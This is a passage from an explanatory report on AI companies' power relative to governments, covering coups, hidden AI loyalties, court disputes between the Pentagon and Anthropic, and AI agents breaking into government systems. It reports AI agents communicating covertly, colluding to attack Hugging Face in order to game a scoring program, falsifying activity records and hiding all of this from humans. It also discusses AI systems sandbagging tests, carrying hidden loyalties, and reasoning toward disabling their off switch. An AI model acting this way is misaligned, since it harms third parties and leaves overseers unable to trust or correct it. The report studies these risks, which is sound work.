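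A company could build its own power stations to depend less on the grid, or move some of its data centres abroad, though moving would give another government the same hold over it. The company could also use AI lawyers to fight every order in court, but this works only if officials respect the courts. It might also gain some legitimacy by being useful, because many voters would blame a government that switched off an AI service that hospitals and schools relied on.

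None of this would stop the police from entering the company's premises, so a company that meant to defy its government would need a way to counter armed force.

### Protection from the company's own AI

*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, June 2026) describes how a company might become stronger than its government, starting with ordinary self-defence. Just as the police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, people will need AI to protect themselves from AI. Software developers already use it to find and repair security flaws before attackers can exploit them. Auditors may need it to follow fraud that happens too fast for people to see, and eventually every army may rely on it to defend against other armies' AI.

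This dependence does little harm while several companies sell equally good systems. The leading American companies have stayed within a few months of one another, so a defence ministry that distrusted one could buy from another. But once AI greatly sped up AI research, a lead of a few months would matter far more, for companies as well as countries. If ability doubled every two weeks, a three-month lead would make the leader's systems about 90 times as capable as its nearest rival's.

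At that point, Cotra writes, there might be no other AI or human institution able to defend against the leader's system. If that system were Claude, people might have to rely on Claude itself for protection against it.

If the leading company sold its system to the government, the police and armed forces would depend on a single supplier. The government would in effect be relying on double agents if that AI were loyal to the company or its chief executive. If the company instead kept its best system to itself, it would have a vast superintelligent workforce that nobody else could match. Cotra thinks it plausible that the company could then quickly develop weapons that threatened the US military.

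Governments already depend on single suppliers without obeying them. Only Lockheed Martin makes the F-35 fighter, and it has never used this to overrule the Pentagon. If it tried, most of its engineers would refuse to help, and the aircraft would keep flying for a while without the company's cooperation. An AI supplier would be in a stronger position if it had few human employees, its systems gave advice and made decisions as well as carrying them out, and nobody else understood those systems well enough to take over. A government might not let one company reach that position, and most defence ministries would at least try to keep a second supplier.

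The secret route is harder for the company. Weapons need materials, factories and testing, and Binder calculated that industry would take months or years to double even if robots did all the work. If Anthropic spent its entire $94 billion on automated factories that doubled every year and sold nothing, it would take almost six years to match the $5.4 trillion of capital that American factories held in 2022. With $2 trillion from investors, it would take less than a year and a half, but the company couldn't raise that much in secret.

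Unlike other ways a company could secretly become stronger than its government, hacking needs no factories. The danger of this happening in secret therefore depends more on how well governments protect their computers than on how fast industry can grow.

### Why coups have needed many people

A coup is an illegal seizure of power by a small group, usually soldiers or officials. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. A few battalions have sometimes been enough, provided the rest of the army stayed out.

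Established democracies hardly ever have coups. An officer who wants to start one has to find others willing to join, and each person asked might refuse or report the plan. Soldiers also watch one another, and if most expect the rest to stay loyal to the elected government, joining looks wrong and foolish. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* adds two more protections, professional norms and the number of separate officials who can block an order, and points out that all these protections depend on whoever seizes power needing many people to cooperate.

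Forethought thinks AI could weaken this protection in three ways, which it calls risk factors.

1. **AI loyal to one leader.** An institution might replace its staff with systems that put one person's orders above everything else. Nobody would have to intend a coup. An army in a hurry might deploy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling what they should do when the two conflict. In a company, managers might decide that ethical limits on an AI engineer made it less productive, and drop them.
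2. **Hidden loyalties.** A system might appear to serve a government while secretly favouring someone else, as a spy does. If AI did most of the work of developing new AI, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next until it reached systems that the state used. Forethought thinks company executives are the likeliest source, because they have the most control over how their systems develop.
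3. **Exclusive access.** A few people might have far better AI than everybody else. Rising costs could leave only one or two frontier companies, and safety rules could keep the most dangerous abilities from the public and from most employees. The chief executive might demand access anyway.

These risks make each other worse. An executive with exclusive access to stronger AI would find it easier to conceal a system's hidden loyalty from auditors with weaker AI, and a system with a hidden loyalty could deliberately do badly in tests to hide its abilities from outsiders.

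The more people work on a secret project, the more likely it is that one of them will reveal it. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours, and one of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. An equally ambitious project with a staff of ten would have far fewer people who could leak its secrets or question whether it should exist.

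For now, a hidden loyalty would be hard to create and easy to find. In 2025 Forethought thought that developers could train only basic deception into models, and that doing so in a prominent system would take a lot of technical work that colleagues would probably notice. Detection methods should improve as deception does, but they may improve more slowly, or auditors may not get enough access to use them.

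The first two risk factors also depend on the government's cooperation. A company can't make an army's robots loyal to its chief executive unless the army buys robots built with the company's AI, and the army can refuse. Exclusive access, the factor Cotra's argument depends on most, can arise entirely inside a company.

### Can a probability be put on this?

The November 2026 post *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend.

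Most of this risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader come to about 8%, probably meaning 8 of the 23 percentage points. nonplus puts them this low mostly because the company's own government could notice its growing power and stop it.

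These are guesses by one person, nonplus, who describes them as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a question into parts makes the reasoning easier to criticise, but it adds no data, and small errors multiply. If a takeover requires four things to happen and someone gives each an even chance, the combined probability is about 6%. Raising each guess to 60% gives 13%, and lowering each to 40% gives less than 3%. Few people could say with confidence which of the three sets of guesses was best.

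Accounting for the two assumptions also lowers these probabilities. If superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century and alignment then has a 60% chance of success (both figures are invented), the 23% falls to 11% and the 8% to about 4%. The drop is not entirely reassuring, because the machines take over in some of the excluded cases.

The 8% covers only outcomes in which a tiny group controls the whole future, so it is also not an estimate of the chance that a company becomes stronger than its government. It excludes a company that could safely ignore one country's laws, and one whose power was spread among 500 shareholders. The chance of an outcome like these could well be higher.

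The reason behind the number is more useful than the number. It combines two claims, that governments have the means to stop a company and that they will see the danger and act in time. The first is stronger, at least while the company depends on their territory and on human staff. AI 2027, a forecasting project, runs exercises in which people play the leaders of governments and companies as AI starts to automate its own development. The governments are sometimes "asleep at the wheel", and the leading company ends up with the power. Role-play can't establish how often this would happen, but it shows that reasonable people playing a government don't always use its powers.

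Suppose a government needs six months to notice a problem, agree on what to do and act. Factories that doubled every year would grow by only 40% in that time, but AI that doubled in ability every two months would become eight times as capable. A government that watches only for new factories and power stations could therefore miss the more urgent danger from rapidly improving AI.

### A takeover without a fight

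The government might never give an order that the company wanted to refuse. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process in which companies replace people with AI, use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and grow richer still from the results. Like Binder, they fear that a state that no longer needed its people's work or taxes would have less reason to serve them.

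In 2025, individual income taxes and payroll taxes brought in more than four-fifths of American federal revenue. In a scenario imagined by 80,000 Hours, AI companies provide most federal revenue by 2032. The president wants to block a merger between two of them, but gives up when the government's AI advisers, which one of the companies built, predict economic collapse if the merger fails. No one has broken the law, and outsiders cannot tell whether the advice was honest.

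In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup paper, described a scenario in which elections carry on as usual. The candidate who promises voters the most money wins, and people are content because they are getting rich. But a small group of oligarchs decides on investment and foreign policy.

A government that needs a company's money has a strong reason to take the company over, so money alone gives a company limited power over its government. Saudi Arabia has depended for decades on the revenue of one oil company, Aramco, which American firms originally owned. The Saudi government bought a quarter of it in 1973, a majority the next year and the rest by 1980. It could do this because the oil was in Saudi ground and because it could still get honest advice about what the company was worth. Officials who learned everything they knew about an AI company from that company's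 AI would be in a weaker position.

### Joining forces, or taking over

An alliance between a company leader and a head of government is more dangerous than a company acting alone. The company has the best AI, and the politician has the army, legal authority and at least some public support. The government's power to monitor and stop the company gives no protection if the head of government is the company's partner.

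AI could also free such a leader from officials who refuse or delay. Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of American presidential power, and that AI removes those limitations. A president can't read every file or watch every official, and has to work through people with views of their own. With enough AI, a president could do far more of this work without them.

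An alliance may be hard to tell apart from ordinary public control. In October 2026 President Trump announced that taxpayers would receive a 40% stake in a new shipyard that the defence company Anduril planned to build in Maryland. Herbst (2026), in *The Charter*, could not find out how the stake would work or whether it came with any say in decisions. He thought the announcement could equally well mean that the government was taking control of a defence firm or that the two were becoming the same thing.

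A state's most obvious response to a company that has grown too strong is to nationalise it, by taking ownership or control. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thought that partial or full nationalisation, with the executive branch deciding which models to release and what goals to give them, was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. That seems right for the United States and even more so for China, because governments rarely leave a decisive weapon in private hands once they understand what it is.

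Governments have taken over whole industries before. The US government took control of the railways in December 1917 because they could not cope with wartime traffic, and returned them in March 1920. Most of the same people kept running the trains. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no power to do so, and he gave them back. A government can seize an industry quickly, and a court can reverse the seizure if the president obeys the ruling.

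A frontier AI company would be harder for a government to take over than a railway. The government could occupy the data centres and copy the models, but it would also need people who understood them. If it waited until AI had replaced most of the staff, it would have fewer employees to persuade, but it would have to make sure that the systems it seized obeyed it and not the company's former owner.

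Forethought's *AGI and World Government* tentatively favours a government-led project over a private one if the first AGI project might grow into a world government. A private AGI would by default answer to the chief executive or to the company's governance structure. Company boards are meant to supervise a business and are untested at overseeing political power, and the chief executive might outwit the board or make a deal with it.

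In their study of coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn against centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Merging every project into one would remove the competitors that might expose an abuse, and could give the single project a lead of many years. In one of their invented scenarios, the scientist whom the government appointed to run its project seizes power. Nationalisation prevents a company from being stronger than the state by giving the state more power, which helps only if courts and the legislature can still restrain the people who run the government.

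A less drastic option is for the government to buy a share of each company. The Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) describes the proposal for the American government to do this as fundamentally unworkable. Even if it worked, a finance ministry that earned billions from AI profits would have a reason to let the companies grow.

### The East India Company

A private company has ruled a large country before. In 1600 Elizabeth I gave the East India Company, a group of London merchants, a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Charles II's charter of 1661 let the company raise troops and make war on non-Christian rulers, mainly to protect its trading posts. For almost a century it remained a minor military power in India. Then, during wars with its French rival in the 1740s and 1750s, it began training large numbers of Indian soldiers, known as sepoys, in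 European methods.

In 1757 Robert Clive led about 3,000 of the East India Company's men against the ruler of Bengal, whose army was perhaps fifteen times as large. Most of that army stood aside because its commander, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed to help the Company in return for the throne. An AI with a hidden loyalty might similarly fail its owner at a decisive moment. In 1765, after the Company had helped defeat his forces, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces.

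The Company now taxed some 20 million people or more. It used the money to pay soldiers, who conquered more territory, which brought in more taxes. By 1803 its army had at least 200,000 men and, by the usual estimates, was about twice the size of Britain's own.

The British government got control of the Company because it ran out of money. A terrible famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770, the wars were expensive, and in 1772 a banking crisis left the Company unable to pay its debts. The Company asked for help, and in 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million. A separate act required the Company to show ministers its correspondence about governing India, and Parliament also named the first governor-general and his council.

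The Company still had much influence in London, where many members of Parliament owned its shares. When Charles James Fox tried to put it under much tighter control in 1783, the Company campaigned against his bill, George III pressed the House of Lords to reject it, and the government fell. But the next prime minister, William Pitt, passed a milder act in 1784 that created a Board of Control, which could change the Company's orders on war, taxes and government. Parliament later took away the Company's trading monopolies, and after much of its Bengal army rebelled in 1857, the Crown took over its territory and remaining troops.

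The East India Company became stronger than the government of Bengal but never stronger than the government of Britain. A frontier AI company might similarly obey Washington and still be able to dictate terms to a small country that relied on its systems for tax collection, policing and defence.

The comparison also somewhat supports the view that a home government can regain control. Parliament could refuse to renew the Company's charter, the Royal Navy protected its trade, and its directors and most of its shareholders lived under British law. Frontier companies depend on their home states in similar ways and, unlike the Company, have no legal right to raise an army.

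In other respects, Parliament had an easier task than a government facing a frontier company would. The East India Company's army was half a world away and could not have marched on London. A frontier company's machines would be inside the country it might challenge, so the police could reach them more easily, but the machines could also threaten the government directly. The East India Company also had no better weapons than the British army and navy, and it relied on human soldiers, who could and did rebel.

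Parliament also had plenty of time. A letter to India and its reply could take a year or more, and 27 years passed between Clive's victory and the creation of the Board of Control. An AI company's lead might become decisive in a small fraction of that time. The Company's debts may still be the most useful part of the story for a modern government. If a frontier company has to keep raising billions from investors to buy chips, its government has many chances to set conditions. The government would lose those chances if the company's automated factories paid for their own expansion.

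## Who has had the upper hand since 2025, companies or governments?

The American government has had the upper hand when it has used its legal powers against an AI company. Companies have had more control over who gets a new model first and how soon officials hear about accidents. No frontier company has openly defied a binding order, so nobody has tested whether one could.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

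American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive hacking and for analysing foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons select and kill targets by themselves.

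The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how this arrangement broke down. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. The Pentagon did not want a supplier to have any say over lawful operations. Its negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, said Anthropic had expected officers to call the company in real time if they needed an exception.

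On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree and made two threats that were hard to reconcile. He could declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain and ban it. Or he could use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the ban and forbade military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon the same day.

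Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, and two courts reached opposite conclusions about them. The older law covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that Anthropic did not fit this description and that the government had illegally punished it for publicly criticising the Pentagon. She pointed out that Michael had emailed Anthropic about the contract the day after the formal designation, saying "we are very close here". She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

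The second law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's designation under this law on 25 September by two votes to one. Anthropic had argued that it could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. The majority also said it did not matter that the company's motives might be noble.

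Judge Karen Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Thayer (2026) had taken the other side after Lin's decision, arguing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but that the military needs certainty from a supplier it depends on.

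On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Five weeks later the court had not decided, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree to rehear it.

Neither side has got what it originally wanted. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but it never got Claude without the two restrictions, and it never used the Defense Production Act, which might have forced Anthropic to drop them. Anthropic kept its restrictions but lost a major customer. It says the ban has cost it billions of dollars, although investors bought nearly $94 billion of its shares in November.

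The Pentagon could accept this outcome because it had alternatives. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors, none of which would ever have a veto over the military. A defence secretary with only one possible supplier could not have said that.

### Choosing who gets the model

Anthropic had much more freedom when it decided who could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. No American law required it to get permission for a release or to give everyone access. It wanted to keep the model away from criminals while the owners of important software fixed it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, a programme for selected organisations, and named 11 partners, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and one bank, JPMorgan Chase.

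Project Glasswing began with roughly 50 partners, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By June they had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and Anthropic was admitting about 150 more organisations. The independent developer Simon Willison thought restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers sounded necessary because the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026). That is a good defence of the decision, but a private company still decided which banks could check their systems first.

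The government also wanted access to Mythos, and got it. Anthropic briefed senior officials before the announcement. On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump had told every agency to stop using the company's products, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. According to press reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. Lin had suspended Trump's ban with an injunction by then, so the agencies were free to return but not required to. They presumably came back because no other supplier had anything as good. This is the closest thing so far to the dependence on a single company that Cotra worries about, and it developed while the Pentagon was still fighting that company in court.

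In June the US government showed that it could get an AI model withdrawn from use. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking. It also gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Three days later the company received an export control order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order suspended access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. The company couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

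The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor problem. In the company's tests, several weaker models found the same software flaws, and every model it tried could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Anthropic also complained that the letter gave no details and that the company had received only spoken evidence. Outsiders can't easily judge these claims, because nearly all the technical details come from Anthropic. According to InfoQ (2026), the Trump adviser David Sacks said the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem so that Fable could return as soon as possible.

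The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, though it also wrongly blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about misuse, and computing power for official tests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the government's decision to these promises, whereas Anthropic describes them as an extension of work it was already doing. Either way, the government got most of what it asked for without going to court.

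Anthropic believed the order was a mistake but obeyed it the same day. It had good reasons to, since its staff, offices and bank accounts were all within reach of American law. The episode is strong evidence that a government can stop a company that expects to be punished for disobedience, but much weaker evidence that it can stop one that no longer expects this.

### Finding out too late

A government can't give orders about an incident it doesn't know about. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the break-in in August and told the Australian government on 10 September by writing to a public mailbox. OpenAI left the break-in off a list of incidents it published a few days later.

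Australia wanted prompt notice, but OpenAI was following reporting rules it had written itself. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to the Australian publication Information Age. OpenAI apologised, and by November the government was planning stricter rules. The government could do little else about the breach itself, which had ended before either it or OpenAI knew about it.

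The United States was not much better informed. In the middle of the year, OpenAI's agents had got into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Görgen notes that researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions, which OpenAI had not noticed. The Commerce Department did not know about the one on its own website either, though it had recalled Fable, from another company, within days of its release.

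On 29 September, days after these cases became public, about 20 executives and investors had lunch at the White House and signed a "morally binding" commitment, which Trump also signed. It encourages companies to set up internal controls, create a team to prevent accidental intrusions and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to an independent committee, which Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said would be each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports, and the document sets no penalties. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement, but did not say what they would be.

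Görgen sees this as a victory for the companies, which won the right to police themselves just after their systems had got out of control. That is largely right, but the companies did not all want the same thing. Amodei had met the Senate majority leader the day before with suggestions for a law on catastrophic risks. The administration also kept all its powers when it signed, including the power to restrict access to a model, as it had done with Fable in June.

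California instead sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had endangered the public by building AI without adequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The suit concerns an attack in July by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California says the attack was foreseeable, while OpenAI has called it a "warning shot". The suit was still unresolved in early December.

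Much may depend on what OpenAI's managers knew. Görgen cites a New York Times report that employees had warned them, months before the attack, that nobody was monitoring new models adequately during tests. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask a court to order OpenAI to hand over its internal records. Those records would give officials information they could not otherwise get, but perhaps a year or more after it would have been most useful.

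### What the money can buy

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune, and Anthropic's had reached $47 billion earlier in the year. Most national governments collect less than that. But California's state budget is about $320 billion, more than six times OpenAI's revenue, and the US federal government spends around $7 trillion a year.

Revenue also overstates what a company is free to spend. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which means it spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. Governments have commitments too, mainly pensions and health care, but they can raise taxes.

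Companies look even larger when measured by stock market value. Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, notes that Nvidia is worth almost as much as Germany produces in a year. But Germany produces that much every year, while Nvidia's shareholders could collect the sum only once, by finding a buyer for the entire company.

The comparison is more worrying for governments in AI research. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the $3.3 billion that the US government put into non-defence AI research in 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI the year before. The figures aren't quite comparable, since the first leaves out military research and the second covers much more than research. Even so, a gap of more than thirtyfold helps explain why companies have so much of the expertise, and why officials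 have trouble judging claims like Anthropic's about Fable.

The companies also own very large data centres. Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers. That is nearly the output of a large nuclear reactor. But a data centre gives its owner no way to keep out soldiers or police.

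A data center of that size needs many kinds of permission. When xAI built its first Colossus in Memphis, it could not get enough grid electricity quickly, so it brought in gas turbines. It ran them for about a year before the county health department granted a permit for 15 of them in July 2025. xAI did need the permit, but it had already trained models during the dispute. Local officials might have had more influence if they had acted before the turbines were running.

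AI companies depend on governments for their chips and their legal form. Their processors come mostly from factories in Taiwan, whose safety depends partly on American military support. OpenAI could restructure in October 2025 only after the attorneys general of California and Delaware each agreed, with conditions, not to oppose it. Anthropic also relied almost entirely on lawsuits to defend itself against the Pentagon. By suing, it accepted that judges could rule against it, as the appeals court did.

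### Do technology companies have a kind of sovereignty?

The political analyst Ian Bremmer argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021 that the world was becoming "technopolar", meaning that large technology companies now shape world politics alongside states. Bremmer wrote, in a passage quoted by Segal, that these companies "exercise a form of sovereignty" over digital space, which regulators cannot fully reach. For example, social networks decide who may speak on them, and cloud providers decide whom to serve. Newman makes a similar case with newer examples, such as Musk's Starlink satellites, which provide internet access and battlefield intelligence in Ukraine.

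Segal accepts much of this. He expects that AI companies could set technical standards before governments do, and could cut off weaker states from models or computing power in a dispute over tax or regulation. He thinks there is no predictable balance between the companies and the American government, and takes the Pentagon dispute as proof. He advises Washington to build strong working relationships with the companies, and warns that politicising those relationships would slow innovation and make other countries trust American technology less.

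Project Glasswing fits Bremmer's description well, since a company controlled access to something that governments wanted and had no rule for. The Fable order doesn't fit it as well, because if sovereignty means final authority, the Commerce Department had it in June. Companies that operate in digital space still have offices in San Francisco that are subject to American law. The technopolar thesis therefore works better as an account of what companies do when governments leave them alone.

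It is also more convincing outside the United States. Australia had no comparable way to put pressure on OpenAI, whose managers, models and main data centres were abroad. It could fine the company or ban its products, but a ban would also hurt the Australians who used them. Segal fears that a company might cut off countries like Australia, but on 12 June the US government did so, with an order aimed at foreigners. A country that relies on American AI therefore needs to stay on good terms with both the supplier and the US government.

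### Is talk of superintelligence a source of power?

James O'Sullivan (2025), who lectures on technology and culture at University College Cork, argues in the Noema essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that discussion of superintelligence favours the companies. He points out that the people who warn most loudly about it are often those building it. If the danger is enormous and only a few experts understand it, those experts become indispensable and can ask for huge investments and a large say in the rules. Meanwhile, politicians spend less time on present harms, such as software that dictates every movement of a warehouse worker.

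Some events in 2026 support him. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos made it the gatekeeper, and it then worked closely with the administration on an executive order about advanced AI. On the day of the White House lunch, Trump also signed an order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in their documents. The new term is advertising, since the order, as Görgen reports, defined it exactly as the law already defined the old one and did not mention risk.

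But warnings that help a company can also be true. Glasswing's partners found thousands of real security flaws, and OpenAI's agents did break into other people's computers. O'Sullivan wrote in December 2025 that the story of superintelligence had very little to do with scientific consensus, but the case for taking it seriously has since become considerably stronger, partly because of METR's evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

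Talk of danger also hurt the companies. The Pentagon's argument against Anthropic depended on Claude being powerful enough to make a military operation fail, and officials recalled Fable under an export control order that treated a possible flaw in it as a threat to national security. O'Sullivan is probably right that the companies gain influence by describing their products as almost uncontrollably powerful, but the same description gives governments a reason to take control of them.

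His complaint about attention is harder to answer. The disputes of 2026 were mostly about hacking, weapons and who was in charge, and hardly at all about warehouse workers. But the Pentagon dispute was partly about the surveillance of ordinary people, which is already a concern and which more capable AI would make worse.

### Why stronger systems could change the result

The government's success against Anthropic depended on conditions that might not last. The government had other suppliers that were nearly as good, and Anthropic had thousands of human employees and wanted to go public within the year. If one company were far ahead, banning it would weaken the military that imposed the ban. Federal agencies' return to Anthropic in April suggests that such a ban might not last long.

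Officials would also have less time. Lin's final ruling came six months after the ban, and the appeals court took another four weeks. At the present pace of METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks AI can complete roughly triples every six months. A court that examined a model's abilities in February could be ruling on a very different model by August. The export control worked within hours, but it was the decision based on the least public evidence. Unless governments know much more about the models beforehand, they may be unable to act both quickly and carefully.

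However, governments have not tried very hard yet. The Pentagon never used the Defense Production Act, no government seized a data centre, and the White House asked for promises when it could have asked for reports. Australia's losses from the Medicare breach were small. A government that believed a company was about to become more powerful than the state would probably use measures that would have seemed absurd in a dispute over contract terms. But it would have to believe this in time to act, and in 2026 governments learned of several important events from the companies themselves or from outside researchers.

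All these disputes also involved models that people could still withdraw. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 on the evening it received the order, and the model did not interfere.

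## Would people still control what the machines build?

If a superintelligence did not do what its owner wanted, a company or country could win the race to build one and still have no say over the result. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that escaped human control "might itself become the hierarch", taking the place that a dominant state would otherwise hold. They think a race makes this more likely because it encourages each side to cut corners on safety.

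People could also lose control without any machine disobeying them, if governments and companies stopped needing them.

### How a system gets the wrong goals

Training can give a system misaligned goals, meaning goals its developers did not intend. Developers can't write out everything people care about as instructions, so they reward a system for good results instead, and what they reward can differ from what they want. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that researchers rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent had learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

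Such mistakes do no harm in a game, but the worry is that a very capable system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Bostrom calls this idea instrumental convergence, meaning that the same intermediate aims are useful for many final goals.

Suppose a system's goal is to make as many batteries as possible over ten years, and there is a 10% chance that its operators will shut it down after five. A shutdown would halve its output, so the risk reduces its expected output by 5%. It could avoid that loss by disabling its off switch. The calculation would be the same if it made shoes or cancer drugs. More money, electricity and computer chips would also help with all three goals.

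Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove something similar mathematically in 2021. In a very simplified version, an agent chooses between two doors. One leads to shutdown and the other to a room with three options. If someone assigns values to the four outcomes at random, the best one lies behind the second door three times out of four. Keeping options open therefore serves most possible goals. But developers don't choose goals at random, so the result is little help in predicting how often a trained system would resist them.

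### Is wanting power enough to seize it?

Thorstad accepts that power would be useful for many goals, but argues that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim. Money would help him with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI system would have to care so little about such things that it would permanently disempower humanity to get what it wanted. Misalignment alone doesn't imply this, since a system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but not a threat. Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems show that AI systems would be so indifferent.

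Suppose the battery-making system also considers resisting its operators as bad as losing a tenth of its output. It will then let them switch it off, because resisting would gain it only 5%. But if it could make a thousand times as many batteries by taking over the economy, a penalty of that size would no longer stop it. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment "rapid swamping", and thinks those who warn of it have not shown that developers are likely to build such systems. A rule that the system would never break, however much it stood to gain, would be safer, but developers would need some way to confirm that training had produced one.

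Thorstad also points out that language models understand instructions much better than the agent with the bucket did. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, which gives everyone tumours so it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an old model, whether it would do this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that models can recognise what people would object to, but weaker evidence about how they behave when they work alone towards a goal for days.

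### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Each agent had to break into a program by a specified method and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

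Most of the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face's systems were looking for clues about how to fool the scoring program. They do not seem to have been after the answers, since the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the right data for any of the tasks. But they believed the program would also check whether they had obtained the data by the specified method. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

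The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. METR counted 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. At least one refused, describing the attack as malicious. According to *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, none of the agents told a human. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the rest. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the activity records METR examined, although the falsifications it found were small, obvious trials.

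Haggstrom's *Going rogue* quotes Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, who blamed the design of the test. People had measured success by whether the agents reached an objective, and had deliberately relaxed some of the usual security controls. This explains a good deal, since an agent told to hack and given an impossible task is more likely to cheat than one asked to book a hotel. But Buckley spoke a month before METR published its findings, and a badly designed test doesn't explain why so many agents carried on after recognising that the attack was wrong.

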